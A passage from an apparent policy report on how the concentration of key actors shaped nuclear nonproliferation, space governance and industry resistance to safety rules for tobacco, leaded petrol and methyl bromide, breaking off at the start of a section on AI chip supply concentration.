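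Consensus among so many members was possible when a great power pushed for it and no other great power held out. The small states that disliked the waiver gave way to Washington, but China did not give way in 2016. China had joined the group only in 2004, so in this sense the group's growth did lead to the veto. But if China had stayed outside, the group would have had even less influence over China's reactor sales to Pakistan. China continued these sales despite many members' objections, arguing that it had agreed to them before 1992. Russia also supplied fuel to India after 1992 despite objections.

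The consensus rule lets any member block the reversal of old decisions as well as the adoption of new ones. Withdrawing India's waiver would need the consent of all 48 members, including those that now trade with India. In July 2026 Australia agreed to sell uranium to India (Dutta, 2026, *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*). India therefore gets much of the trade it wanted without the obligations of membership.

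### How the Khan network went around the suppliers

A. Q. Khan showed how much nuclear technology private firms could supply without government involvement, though the supplier groups had assumed that governments controlled nuclear exports. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers home to Pakistan. Pakistan then bought much of what it needed from European companies, often as individual parts that no control list covered.

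Khan later used the same contacts to sell enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and his network set out to provide Libya with a complete plant. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, a company in Dubai handled shipments, and engineers and brokers in Europe, Turkey and South Africa supplied the rest. The Malaysian company said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the NSG, but several of the people involved worked in countries that did.

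The network ran for well over a decade, and intelligence work did more than export licensing to expose it. American and British intelligence services had penetrated the network, and in October 2003 they arranged for a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya to be diverted to an Italian port. Libya announced in December that it was giving up its weapons programme. In early 2004 Khan confessed on television, and Pakistan pardoned him.

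A count of supplier states would have missed most of this trade, because companies and individuals carried it out. In April 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every country, whether or not it belonged to a supplier group, to pass and enforce laws against such trade. This made many more governments responsible for controlling it, though some had little ability to inspect exports.

### Why only nine states have the bomb

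Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, though the claim about small numbers implies that the spread of supply should have led to more. Just three of the nine got them after the NPT took effect. South Africa also built a few bombs but dismantled them. As a presidential candidate in 1960, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. In 1963 he feared that 15 to 25 might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Rosenthal and Stern write that most developed states now have the means to acquire them.

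The NPT is the most obvious explanation, but states that wanted the bomb had good reason not to sign. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. Comparing members with non-members may therefore show only which states had already decided against nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study by estimating how willing each state was to join such treaties. They still found that members were less likely to pursue the bomb. Their result supports the treaty explanation, though no statistical correction can fully account for governments' private intentions.

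Inspections have a mixed record. Before 1991 Iraq hid a large programme from the IAEA, whose inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared. Many states later gave inspectors wider access. Detecting a violation was not enough to stop North Korea, which joined the treaty, left it in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Alliances probably explain some of the most important cases of restraint. West Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could all have built nuclear weapons but relied on American protection instead. The United States also threatened to withdraw that protection, notably to stop secret weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan. But American protection did not stop Britain or France from building their own weapons.

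The simplest explanation is that most states did not want the bomb very much. Sweden gave up a serious programme in the 1960s. R. Scott Kemp argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that many countries could have built basic centrifuges without foreign help, so politics must explain their restraint more than export controls do. Export controls still delay programmes, as Libya's failure suggests, and how much a government wants a weapon depends partly on how long the effort would take and how much it would cost.

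These explanations overlap too much to separate, but in many of them the United States appears as treaty sponsor, protector or source of threats. For much of the period, the Soviet Union also wanted to keep the number of nuclear states low. Supply spread to dozens of countries while the power to reward and punish stayed concentrated, which may be why the spread did less damage than Kennedy expected. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider nonproliferation the only multilateral approach to powerful military technology with a strong precedent. They add that it has worked largely on regional powers, because the great powers never accepted such intrusive inspections.

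### Iran and the treaty in 2025 and 2026

Iran, one of Khan's customers, is now the hardest test of this system. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA inspection, and they attacked Iran again in 2026. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported in November that inspectors had still not been allowed into the damaged sites. The IAEA has not been able to verify Iran's stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium since June 2025. The bombing may have delayed an Iranian weapon, but outsiders now know less about how close Iran is to building one.

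In September 2026 the IAEA voted to refer Iran to the Security Council. Two months later the Xinhua news agency reported that Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, had called for a review of whether to leave the NPT. By 23 November lawmakers had registered bills to withdraw, according to the Russian magazine Profile.

The treaty's members have also failed to agree on a joint document at their last three review conferences, in 2015, 2022 and May 2026. Each time, a few of the well over a hundred governments present caused the deadlock. The United States blocked agreement in 2015, and Russia did in 2022. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle in 2026 was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused.

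According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five recognised nuclear states worked together in 2026, despite their quarrels, to strip the draft of specific commitments to reduce their own arsenals. This small group of powerful actors found it easy to agree because the agreement served their interests and harmed everyone else's.

To leave the NPT, Iran would have to give three months' notice, and it would be the second state to leave, after North Korea. An Iranian bomb would bring the number of nuclear-armed states to ten, still well below the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared in 1963. But states do not make these decisions independently. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible.

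## How space rules changed as more states and firms reached orbit

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, seventeen months before they opened the NPT for signature. It is still the basis of space law. At the time, only these two states could land a spacecraft on the Moon or plausibly put weapons in orbit. The treaty is often described as a bargain between the only two states that could reach orbit, but this is not quite accurate because France had launched a small satellite on its own rocket in 1965.

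### What the two space powers traded

*The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space policy, recounts that President Johnson proposed the treaty in May 1966, three months after a Soviet probe made the first soft landing on the Moon. American officials wanted to rule out territorial claims before astronauts arrived, and to show that the superpowers could still cooperate during the Vietnam War. Both governments submitted drafts on 16 June. The chief American negotiator recalled that the two sides already agreed on 80% of the content, mostly because both had borrowed from earlier UN resolutions and the 1959 treaty on Antarctica.

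| Issue | American position | Soviet position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The Moon and other celestial bodies | All of outer space | All of outer space |
| Visits to bases on the Moon | Full access at all times | Only on a basis of reciprocity | Reciprocity, with reasonable notice |
| Stations for tracking satellites | Each host country decides whom to admit | A host that admits one country must admit all | The host decides, after considering requests |
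| Military equipment on the Moon | Allowed for peaceful purposes | Banned | Allowed for peaceful purposes |

The second and third issues were the hardest. The Soviet Union gave up its demand for equal access to tracking stations, and in return the United States accepted reciprocity.

The treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit. It bans military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon, but not in orbit. Dembling and Arons (1967), in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*, explained that both superpowers had already launched military satellites, so a wider ban would have raised disputes that belonged in disarmament talks. India's delegation called the omission of conventional weapons "disastrous". The negotiators did not define "outer space" or "the province of all mankind".

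The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which handled the negotiations, had 28 members and worked by consensus, so any member could formally have blocked the treaty. In practice, the superpowers settled the difficult points in private, and most members saw the results too late to change them. An Indian delegate brought his own complete draft treaty in July 1966, but a Lebanese colleague persuaded him not to submit it, for fear of upsetting cooperation between the superpowers. Smaller states did win some changes. At Brazil's urging, the negotiators moved a promise that space activities would benefit all countries from the preamble into the first article.

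The small number of space powers probably made the Outer Space Treaty faster to negotiate, but the treaty may also have succeeded because the United States and the Soviet Union gave up little by agreeing to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. Missiles on the ground and in submarines were cheaper and more accurate than bombs in orbit. No state is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit since, but it is hard to tell how much of that restraint is due to the treaty.

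### From treaties to voluntary guidelines

The committee produced three more treaties by 1975, on rescuing astronauts, paying for damage and registering satellites. Its membership grew from 37 in 1973 to 47 in 1977, according to Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*. It now has 110 members.

| Text | Committee members | Time taken | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | 28 | 6 months from the first drafts | Binding, 118 parties |
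| Moon Agreement, 1979 | 47 | 7 years | Binding, 17 parties |
| Debris guidelines, 2007 | 67 | 13 years after debris joined the agenda | Voluntary |
| Sustainability guidelines, 2019 | 92 | 9 years | Voluntary |

These times are only roughly comparable. The Outer Space Treaty's time looks especially short because the UN had already adopted many of its principles in 1961 and 1963.

The Moon Agreement declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and promised an international system to govern mining once it became feasible. The committee adopted the text by consensus, but Space Hubs Africa's *International Collaboration* notes that the agreement did not get the five ratifications it needed until 1984. No country that launches its own astronauts has ratified it. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the right to exploit resources, and they risked little by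 joining the consensus because they could still decline to ratify. Conflict over who would profit from the Moon explains the failure better than the arrival of new space powers, since these two were still by far the leading ones in 1979.

A smaller group, a technical committee that space agencies formed in 1993, did much of the work on debris. It agreed on its own guidelines in 2002, and the UN committee based its 2007 guidelines on them, with less technical detail. Under the UN guidelines, states should avoid deliberately destroying satellites in ways that leave long-lived debris. China's space agency had belonged to the technical committee for over a decade when China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile in January 2007, a few months before the UN committee adopted its guidelines. The strike created more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track.

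The 21 sustainability guidelines of 2019 cover matters such as sharing information and checking for possible collisions. Putting them into practice has been slow. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) reports that in June an expert group could not agree on recommendations for carrying out two of them, one of which asks states to share contact details for satellite operators.

### Two groups preparing for the Moon

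The United States has since taken an approach that does not need the committee's consent. In October 2020 it and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and beyond. The signatories claim that mining "does not inherently constitute" the national appropriation that the Outer Space Treaty forbids. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*), and Vietnam became the 78th later that month.

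The Artemis Accords gained signatories quickly because the text was already fixed and each new country only had to accept it. But a country can sign without having a space programme, as SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026) points out, so the number of signatories is weak evidence of whether the rules will work. China and Russia have not signed. In 2021 they announced a rival project, the International Lunar Research Station, which about a dozen other countries had joined by 2025. Thailand has joined both. The United States and China are the obvious key actors for rules on lunar mining, and they have no agreement with each other on it.

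### More countries, one dominant company

By 2022, eleven countries had put a satellite into orbit on their own rockets, counting Russia as the successor to the Soviet Union. More than 90 had owned or operated a satellite, but they usually paid someone else to launch it.

Satellite ownership has become much more concentrated since 2019. *At the start of 2019, fewer than 2,000 active satellites circled Earth* (Space Daily, 2026) reports that the largest fleet then made up roughly a tenth of the total, so the effective number of operators was at least about ten. In May 2019 the American company SpaceX began launching satellites for Starlink, its internet network. McDowell (2026), in *Satellite statistics*, counted 16,810 active satellites on 17 September 2026, of which 11,114, or 66%, were Starlinks. With one company holding that share, the effective number of operators cannot exceed 2.3, however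 many others there are.

The number of countries in space and the concentration of satellites therefore rose together. The first trend should have made space harder to govern since 2019, and the second should have made it easier. Both predictions are partly right, depending on the rule.

### Avoiding collisions

Satellites in low orbits travel at more than seven kilometres a second, so a collision between two of them can destroy both and scatter debris across the orbits of others. When two satellites are due to pass too close to each other, at least one operator has to move its satellite, and no treaty sets a rule for which operator that should be.

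Concentration makes this easier to arrange. SpaceX owns 66% of active satellites. If near misses were equally likely between any two active satellites, 44% would be between two Starlinks, which SpaceX can handle by itself. Another 45% would involve a Starlink and someone else's satellite, and 11% would not involve SpaceX. Real satellites are not spread at random, but this rough calculation helps explain why an agreement with SpaceX is more useful than one with any other operator. NASA made one in 2021, under which Starlinks move out of the way and NASA's satellites generally stay on course.

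SpaceX also has a strong reason to be careful, because debris near its satellites threatens its own business more than anyone else's. In January 2026 it said it would lower about 4,400 Starlink satellites from roughly 550 to 480 kilometres, where there is less debris and a dead satellite falls out of orbit sooner. SpaceX did not need anyone else to do the same, which fits Olson's point about members with a large share of the benefit.

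When one company runs many satellites, other operators depend on its systems to avoid collisions. In 2019 the European Space Agency moved a satellite to avoid a Starlink satellite after a fault in SpaceX's alert system kept SpaceX staff from seeing updated warnings. In 2021 China told the UN that its space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites, and reminded the United States that governments are responsible for their companies in space. The American government replied that the risk had not been high enough to require a warning. SpaceX's size did not help settle that dispute, because the two governments disagreed about what counted as dangerous.

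### Who left the debris

Most catalogued debris is in higher orbits than Starlink's. McDowell's figures divide low Earth orbit into a lower and an upper part:

| Objects in low Earth orbit, September 2026 | Lower part | Upper part |
|---|---|---|
| Active satellites | 14,468 | 1,393 |
| Starlinks among them | 11,114 | 0 |
| Dead satellites | 212 | 1,735 |
| Rocket stages | 127 | 885 |
| Catalogued debris | 35 | 9,198 |
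| Debris from anti-satellite weapons | 8 | 2,628 |

In the lower part of low Earth orbit, traces of air slow debris so that it falls within years, but in the upper part it can stay for decades or centuries. SpaceX's good behaviour therefore does little for the upper part, which has the most debris. Governments and older operators created most of that debris.

Anti-satellite weapons created almost a quarter of the catalogued debris still in orbit. Only four countries have destroyed satellites with them, the United States, Russia (including the Soviet Union), China and India, yet there is no binding ban on destructive tests. In 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive tests of missiles against satellites, and more than 30 other countries have since made similar promises. That December, 155 countries voted for a UN resolution calling on all countries to do the same. China and Russia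 voted against it, and India abstained.

Destructive anti-satellite testing is a clear case of a few actors failing to agree. Most of the countries that promised not to carry out these tests had never been able to, so their restraint changes little. Each of the four countries that have carried one out is a key actor, because a single test can leave thousands of pieces of debris.

### What national licences can do

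The Outer Space Treaty makes governments authorise and continually supervise their companies' activities in space. The American negotiators accepted the Soviet wording of this rule almost unchanged. Dembling and Arons's main example of private activity in space was one American communications company, but they saw that the rule would require at least some licensing even if private spaceflight became common.

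American regulators' rules matter much more now because they license the company that owns two-thirds of active satellites. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission decided that satellites in low orbits must come down within five years of finishing their missions, instead of the 25 years in earlier guidelines. The rule also covers foreign companies that want to serve American customers. The UN's 2007 guidelines set no deadline. One agency could therefore set a stricter rule for most of the world's satellites than a committee of dozens of governments had agreed on in 13 years.

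However, a regulator that oversees one dominant company may come to depend on it. SpaceX launches American astronauts and military satellites, so a threat to withdraw its licences is hard to believe. Smaller companies can also look for a way around the rules. In 2018 an American start-up launched four satellites on an Indian rocket after the Commission had refused permission because they might be too small to track. The Commission fined the company $900,000, but the satellites were already in orbit.

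SpaceX's share may also fall. Amazon is building a network of more than 3,000 satellites, and China plans at least two networks with over 10,000 each. If these are completed, Chinese regulators will matter far more than they do now, and an American rule will cover a smaller part of the traffic.

### Why there have been no new treaties

The UN committee has not produced a treaty since 1979. Martinez, who chaired the group that wrote the 2019 guidelines, thinks that more members give the committee more legitimacy but make consensus harder, and that members have to weaken what they agree. His view is informed evidence for the claim that governance is harder with more actors. But the committee had 47 members when it finished its last treaty, so growth to 110 cannot explain why the treaties stopped, though it may help explain why they have not resumed.

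Great-power rivalry is another explanation. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that asked countries to respect the existing ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. In June 2026 the space committee failed to agree even on a report of its meeting. One of the disputes began when the United States rejected the term "developing countries", which China and others wanted to keep. That dispute could have arisen between two countries without the committee's other 108 members. But rivalry did not prevent the 1967 treaty, and the committee produced no new treaties in the 1990s, when relations between the United States and Russia were much better.

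The leading space powers may also be satisfied with the existing rules. Inside Science quotes Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, predicting that the 1967 treaty would be even more vital in 2067. A vague treaty leaves its most capable members free to do most of what they want. Countries that dislike it can do little to change it, since amendments bind only those that accept them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*. In 2015 the United States passed a law giving its citizens rights to resources they extract in space, without seeking a new treaty. This explanation fits the whole period since 1979 better than the other two, although one official's praise is weak evidence for it.

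### What kept working

Some space rules have worked well with almost every country taking part. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with 194 member states, coordinates the radio frequencies that satellites use and the positions of those that stay above one point on the equator. Its members revise its binding rules every three or four years. In 2019 they agreed that companies planning large networks must launch 10% of their satellites within two years of an initial deadline, half within five and all within seven, or lose part of their claim. This stops companies from reserving frequencies for satellites they never launch.

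Radio coordination is easier than limiting debris because breaking the rules usually hurts the violator too. If two operators use the same frequency in the same place, neither gets a clear signal, so both want an agreement even if they disagree about who should have which frequency. The system is weaker when a government wants to cause interference, as several do when they jam satellite signals.

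Countries also still register their satellites with the UN, which takes little effort. UNOOSA (2026), the UN's space office, reported a record 2,636 objects registered in 2025. But Martinez writes that the office is struggling to keep the register up to date, because its budget and staff have been cut while launches have increased.

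## How concentrated industries blocked safety rules

Several companies acting together can gain the kind of influence over a government that SpaceX may have over its American regulators. The companies in a concentrated industry can agree to limit a dangerous product, but they can just as easily agree to defend it by hiring lobbyists together, paying for research that raises doubts and keeping quiet about what they know.

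### Why small groups often win in politics

Olson used his theory of groups to explain the power of business lobbies. Business as a whole is a large group and has trouble organising, but most industries have few enough companies to lobby without coercion or special rewards. The consumers and workers they affect are usually too numerous to do the same.

Suppose a safety rule would cost each of four companies $50 million a year and would be worth $5 a year to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $500 million a year and the companies would lose $200 million. Any one of the companies would save money by spending $10 million on its own to stop the rule. Few of the people who would benefit would spend even an hour defending it, because each has only $5 a year at stake and one more letter is unlikely to change the outcome.

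Olson thought this advantage had limits. Single industries tend to win tariffs, tax breaks and other favours that few outsiders follow. On issues that divide the whole country, they face unions and other large organisations. He pointed out that American business had failed to stop the growth of welfare programmes and progressive taxes. An industry should therefore find a safety rule easiest to block before the public takes much notice.

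In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Political parties need votes and money, and an industry can offer both. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined enemies, while voters have little reason to study any one of those decisions. Stigler expected industries to ask for subsidies, barriers against new competitors, limits on substitute products and help with fixing prices. In the early 1930s, for example, American states set tighter weight limits on trucks if their railways carried freight over shorter distances and so competed more directly with trucks.

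Stigler's theory also explains why a large company might welcome a safety rule that hurts its smaller rivals more than itself, as DuPont eventually did with CFCs. But the theory gives only weak support to the idea that concentration brings political power. Stigler considered it only a plausible conjecture that more concentrated industries spend more on lobbying. He also found that small companies could have more influence in politics than in the market. For example, when the United States allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest got 3.8%.

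### How cigarette makers agreed on doubt

Six companies made nearly all American cigarettes in 1953, when newspapers reported that cigarette tar had caused cancer in mice. On 14 December, American Tobacco's president, Paul Hahn, gathered the heads of the leading companies at the Plaza Hotel in New York, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The US Department of Justice's brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc v United States* lists the other companies as Philip Morris, Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard. Trinity College's *Fake News* notes that Liggett was the only major company to stay away, and that the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton joined the talks the next day. In a memo later that month, quoted in PBS's *A Council of War*, Hill & Knowlton called the link to cancer "a serious problem of public relations".

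Three weeks after the meeting, the companies published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in 448 newspapers, with an estimated 43 million readers. Fourteen companies and trade associations sponsored it. The sponsors said that scientists did not regard the mouse experiments as conclusive. They also said that they believed their products were not harmful to health and that they would support research into every aspect of smoking and health.

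The companies paid for this research through a joint body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Its first scientific chairman testified in 1960 that the committee had done no studies of tobacco smoke. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of the scientists it funded said their work had anything to do with how smoking affects health.

Claude Teague, a chemist at the tobacco company Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers in 1953 and concluded that the clinical evidence tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In a 1972 memo that SourceWatch reproduces from a later court ruling, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described its strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

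Any one company can break an industry's silence, so silence should be easier to maintain with fewer companies. Suppose each company has a 0.5% chance each year of revealing what it knows, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stay silent for 40 years is about 37% with five companies and less than 0.01% with 50. Even the cigarette makers did not fully trust one another. In 1968 the head of research at Philip Morris wrote that the companies had a "gentleman's agreement" not to run biological experiments on smoke in their own laboratories, and that he suspected some rivals of breaking it.

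The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. The next year Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets and stopped states from requiring a stronger one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not get clear authority over cigarettes until 2009, 55 years after the tobacco companies' 1954 advertisement. The companies were only partly responsible for that delay, since about 40% of American adults smoked in the mid-1960s and several states depended on tobacco farming.

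In Britain, the tobacco industry used voluntary agreements to avoid legislation. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) describes a 1989 planning document from a British tobacco company which shows that companies knew these agreements did not work. The companies promoted them anyway, partly because doing so gave them credibility with governments.

Lawsuits broke up the American tobacco companies' joint defence. Individual smokers had sued for decades with almost no success, but in 1994 states began suing to recover what they had spent on treating smokers, and they had far more money for lawyers. Liggett broke with the other companies and helped the authorities, although CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* puts Liggett's market share at only 2.4%. Unlike DuPont, whose change of position on CFCs mattered because the company was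 so large, Liggett could do great damage because it had inside evidence.

In 1998 the tobacco companies settled with most of the states and agreed to close three joint research and lobbying bodies, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* that the companies had conspired to deceive the public. Her opinion covers their joint committees, shared collections of scientific literature and special accounts that lawyers used to pay for research. But she imposed only minor penalties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She also ordered the companies to publish corrections, which did not appear until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

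Stigler's theory fits well with how tobacco companies responded when Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009. Philip Morris, which had about half the market, supported the law. Some of its rivals opposed it because they thought that limits on advertising would protect Philip Morris's share.

### How the makers of leaded petrol controlled the evidence

The American market for lead additives had only one seller for its first 25 years. In 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel burns unevenly. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey founded the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation in 1924 to sell the compound, and DuPont made much of the supply. The researchers knew that alcohol also reduced knocking, but anyone could make alcohol, while patents protected the lead additive.

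In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and several cities and states banned leaded petrol. Ethyl suspended sales the following spring, and on 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General held a one-day conference in Washington. A Standard Oil executive called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God". Critics such as the physician Alice Hamilton warned that exhaust fumes would spread lead through the streets.

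The Surgeon General then appointed a committee of outside experts, who had about seven months to study the question. They examined 252 men in Ohio and found no good grounds for a ban. But they warned that harm might appear after longer exposure and urged the government to keep studying the matter. The government did not do so, and sales resumed in 1926.

The companies paid for most of the later research. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati with money from Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont. He argued that people naturally absorb and excrete some lead, and that critics should have to prove harm before the government restricted the additive. His laboratory was the leading source of evidence on the subject for about 40 years. A single seller and its partners could dominate the research without conspiring because hardly anyone else was paying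 for it.

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had measured lead to work out the age of the Earth. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried roughly a hundred times the natural amount of lead. The Clean Air Act of 1970 then gave carmakers a reason to turn against leaded fuel. It required much cleaner exhaust, and the best available device, the catalytic converter, stops working if the fuel contains lead. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it had little to lose from a switch to unleaded fuel.

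By 1974 four American companies made lead additives. DuPont had 38% of the market, Ethyl 34%, PPG 16% and Nalco 12%, which gives an effective number of 3.3 companies. All four sued to block limits on lead in petrol that the EPA had announced in 1973, 48 years after the Washington conference. An appeals court upheld the limits in 1976 by five votes to four. Ten years later DuPont supported limits on CFCs, for which it expected to sell substitutes. Additive makers had little to sell in place of lead, because refiners replaced it mostly by changing how they processed petrol.

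The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. As other rich countries stopped using it, a British company called Octel, later renamed Innospec, supplied much of the remaining market for the lead additive. In 2010 Innospec pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep them buying the additive. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, though many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

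### Why methyl bromide outlasted CFCs

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. It destroys ozone, so the Montreal Protocol covers it. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) compares it with CFCs, which is useful because the same treaty and many of the same governments regulated both.

Few companies made either chemical. Gareau names five makers of methyl bromide that took part in the treaty's discussions: Great Lakes Chemical and Ethyl in the United States, Rhône-Poulenc and Atochem in France, and Dead Sea Bromine in Israel. The United States used about 25,000 tonnes of methyl bromide in 1991, almost 40% of the world total, and half of that 25,000 tonnes went to Florida tomatoes and California strawberries. In 1995 the treaty's experts estimated that ending methyl bromide use by 2001 would help the ozone layer more than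 any other remaining measure.

The makers were represented on the committee that advised governments about alternatives, but none of them planned to sell one. The committee's co-chair said that the industry therefore had no business interest in alternatives. In 1995, some committee members thought almost all use could end by 2001, while others thought only a few per cent could. CFC producers had also joined the treaty's technical committees, but they were much more cooperative once they had substitutes to sell.

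Methyl bromide also had no single replacement, so growers had to combine other chemicals and methods to suit their soil, crop and pests. In 1997 governments agreed that industrial countries would end most uses by 2005, but they allowed exemptions for critical uses. These were easier to get than exemptions for CFCs. A CFC use had to be critical for health, safety or the functioning of society, while for methyl bromide a government mainly had to find that going without it would cause a "significant market disruption".

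American growers used this rule effectively. The California Strawberry Commission helped pay for an economic study that found some growers would lose money and market share. Other economists estimated that growers would bear only a fraction of the costs given in the American application. At a 2003 meeting, an American delegate warned that refusing the request "could shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that supported international agreements. Gareau interprets this as a threat to leave the treaty, though the delegate did not say so directly. Governments then allowed almost 10,000 tonnes for American strawberries and tomatoes in 2005, the year the ban was supposed to begin.

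In 2007 American exemptions still exceeded 5,000 tonnes, compared with 700 for the European Union. They shrank as the committee reviewed each year's requests and growers adopted other fumigants. The last exemption for American strawberry fields covered 2016, so these exemptions lasted 12 years. Farmers and shippers can still use methyl bromide to kill pests in goods that cross borders.

Gareau treats profit as the most important factor, since large CFC makers could expect to gain from a ban but methyl bromide makers could not. Most CFC users also had little reason to fight a ban, while strawberry growers, who used methyl bromide, feared losing customers to Chinese and European competitors. The methyl bromide makers' lack of a substitute and the growers' opposition both favored delay, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

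### Profit from the replacement and threats from outside

| Product | Main makers | Delay | Could the makers profit from the replacement? | What weakened their resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 6 in the United States | 55 years from the joint advertisement to FDA authority | No | State lawsuits and internal documents |
| Leaded petrol | 1, later 4, in the United States | 48 years from the 1925 conference to federal limits | Very little | Catalytic converters, the EPA and outside scientists |
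| Methyl bromide | At least 5 worldwide | 12 years of exemptions after the 2005 deadline | No | Yearly reviews and other fumigants |
| CFCs | About 20 worldwide | 13 years from the first warning to the Montreal Protocol | Yes, the largest ones | The ozone hole and expected American rules |

The delays are measured between different kinds of events, so their lengths are only roughly comparable. Still, companies that could profit from the replacement stopped resisting sooner than cigarette makers or sellers of lead additives. Companies may also resist longer when they depend on the product. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* notes that CFCs were one chemical among many for their makers, whereas an oil company would have little left to sell without fossil fuels. Dependence explains the cigarette makers' resistance better than DuPont's defence of lead, because DuPont sold many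 other things.

Halons, a group of gases used in fire extinguishers, show that production of a chemical can end before its makers have a substitute ready to sell. Gareau recounts that industrial countries stopped making halons around 1993, before chemical alternatives were fully on the market. Users could manage without new supplies because they had large stocks and had been releasing much of the gas unnecessarily, for example in tests.

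The other difference is whether an outsider could credibly threaten the dominant companies. American states could threaten cigarette makers with huge damages. The EPA could limit lead, and it had carmakers' support. CFC producers expected strict American rules if the treaty talks failed. The US government was best able to threaten the American methyl bromide industry, but it was asking for exemptions on the industry's behalf and had already moved its own deadline from 2001 to 2005.

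### Whether dispersed industries block rules just as well

These cases show that a few companies can block rules, but they don't show that a larger number of companies would have been less successful. Drope and Hansen found in *New Evidence for the Theory of Groups* that more concentrated industries in the United States were more likely to have politically active associations. Many other statistical studies have failed to find the relationship Olson predicted. One possible reason is that companies often lobby for contracts or exemptions that only they will receive, so free-riding does not hold them back even in an industry with many companies.

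Large groups can also organise if their members get something in return. Olson's example was the American Farm Bureau, which grew from 163,000 members in 1933 to more than 1.5 million in the 1950s. He thought most farmers joined for insurance, technical advice and other services, and that the Bureau's political power was a by-product. The law can also compel members to contribute, as in California, where strawberry growers must pay fees to their commission. Stigler found that barbers and beauticians, who worked in thousands of small shops, had persuaded most American states to license their trades.

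Dispersed companies also took part in the cases above. Tobacco growers' associations helped sponsor the 1954 advertisement, and in 1977 Congress gave small oil refineries several years of looser limits on lead. American controls on encryption collapsed after banks, online shops and many other businesses came to depend on it.

Having few companies should help an industry most in keeping secrets and controlling research, but even here the evidence is mixed. The American sugar industry included many growers and processors, yet it set up a joint research foundation in 1943, 11 years before the cigarette makers' committee began work. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the cigarette makers then hired the foundation's first scientific director. A trade association can choose what to study and publish without involving most of its members, so even an industry with many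 companies may need only a few people to keep its secrets. Splitting up a concentrated industry might therefore barely weaken its opposition to safety rules if its companies still shared an association and had no replacement product to sell.

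## How concentrated the AI chip supply is and what could loosen it

In the 1920s one company sold all the lead additive in the United States, so a regulator could have controlled the product through that company alone. The supply chain for AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, has several similar bottlenecks. One to three companies do nearly all the work at most steps, and five companies own most of the finished chips.

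### From design to data centre

Chip designers such as Nvidia usually pay other companies to make their chips. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares the computing power each designer supplied in the last quarter of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Nvidia supplied 2.96 million (65.5%), Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and China's Huawei 132,000. The squared percentage shares add up to about 4,820, which gives an effective number of 2.1 designers. Such figures are rough, and most of the ranges in *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, span a factor of two. But doubling Huawei's figure would raise the effective number only to 2.2.

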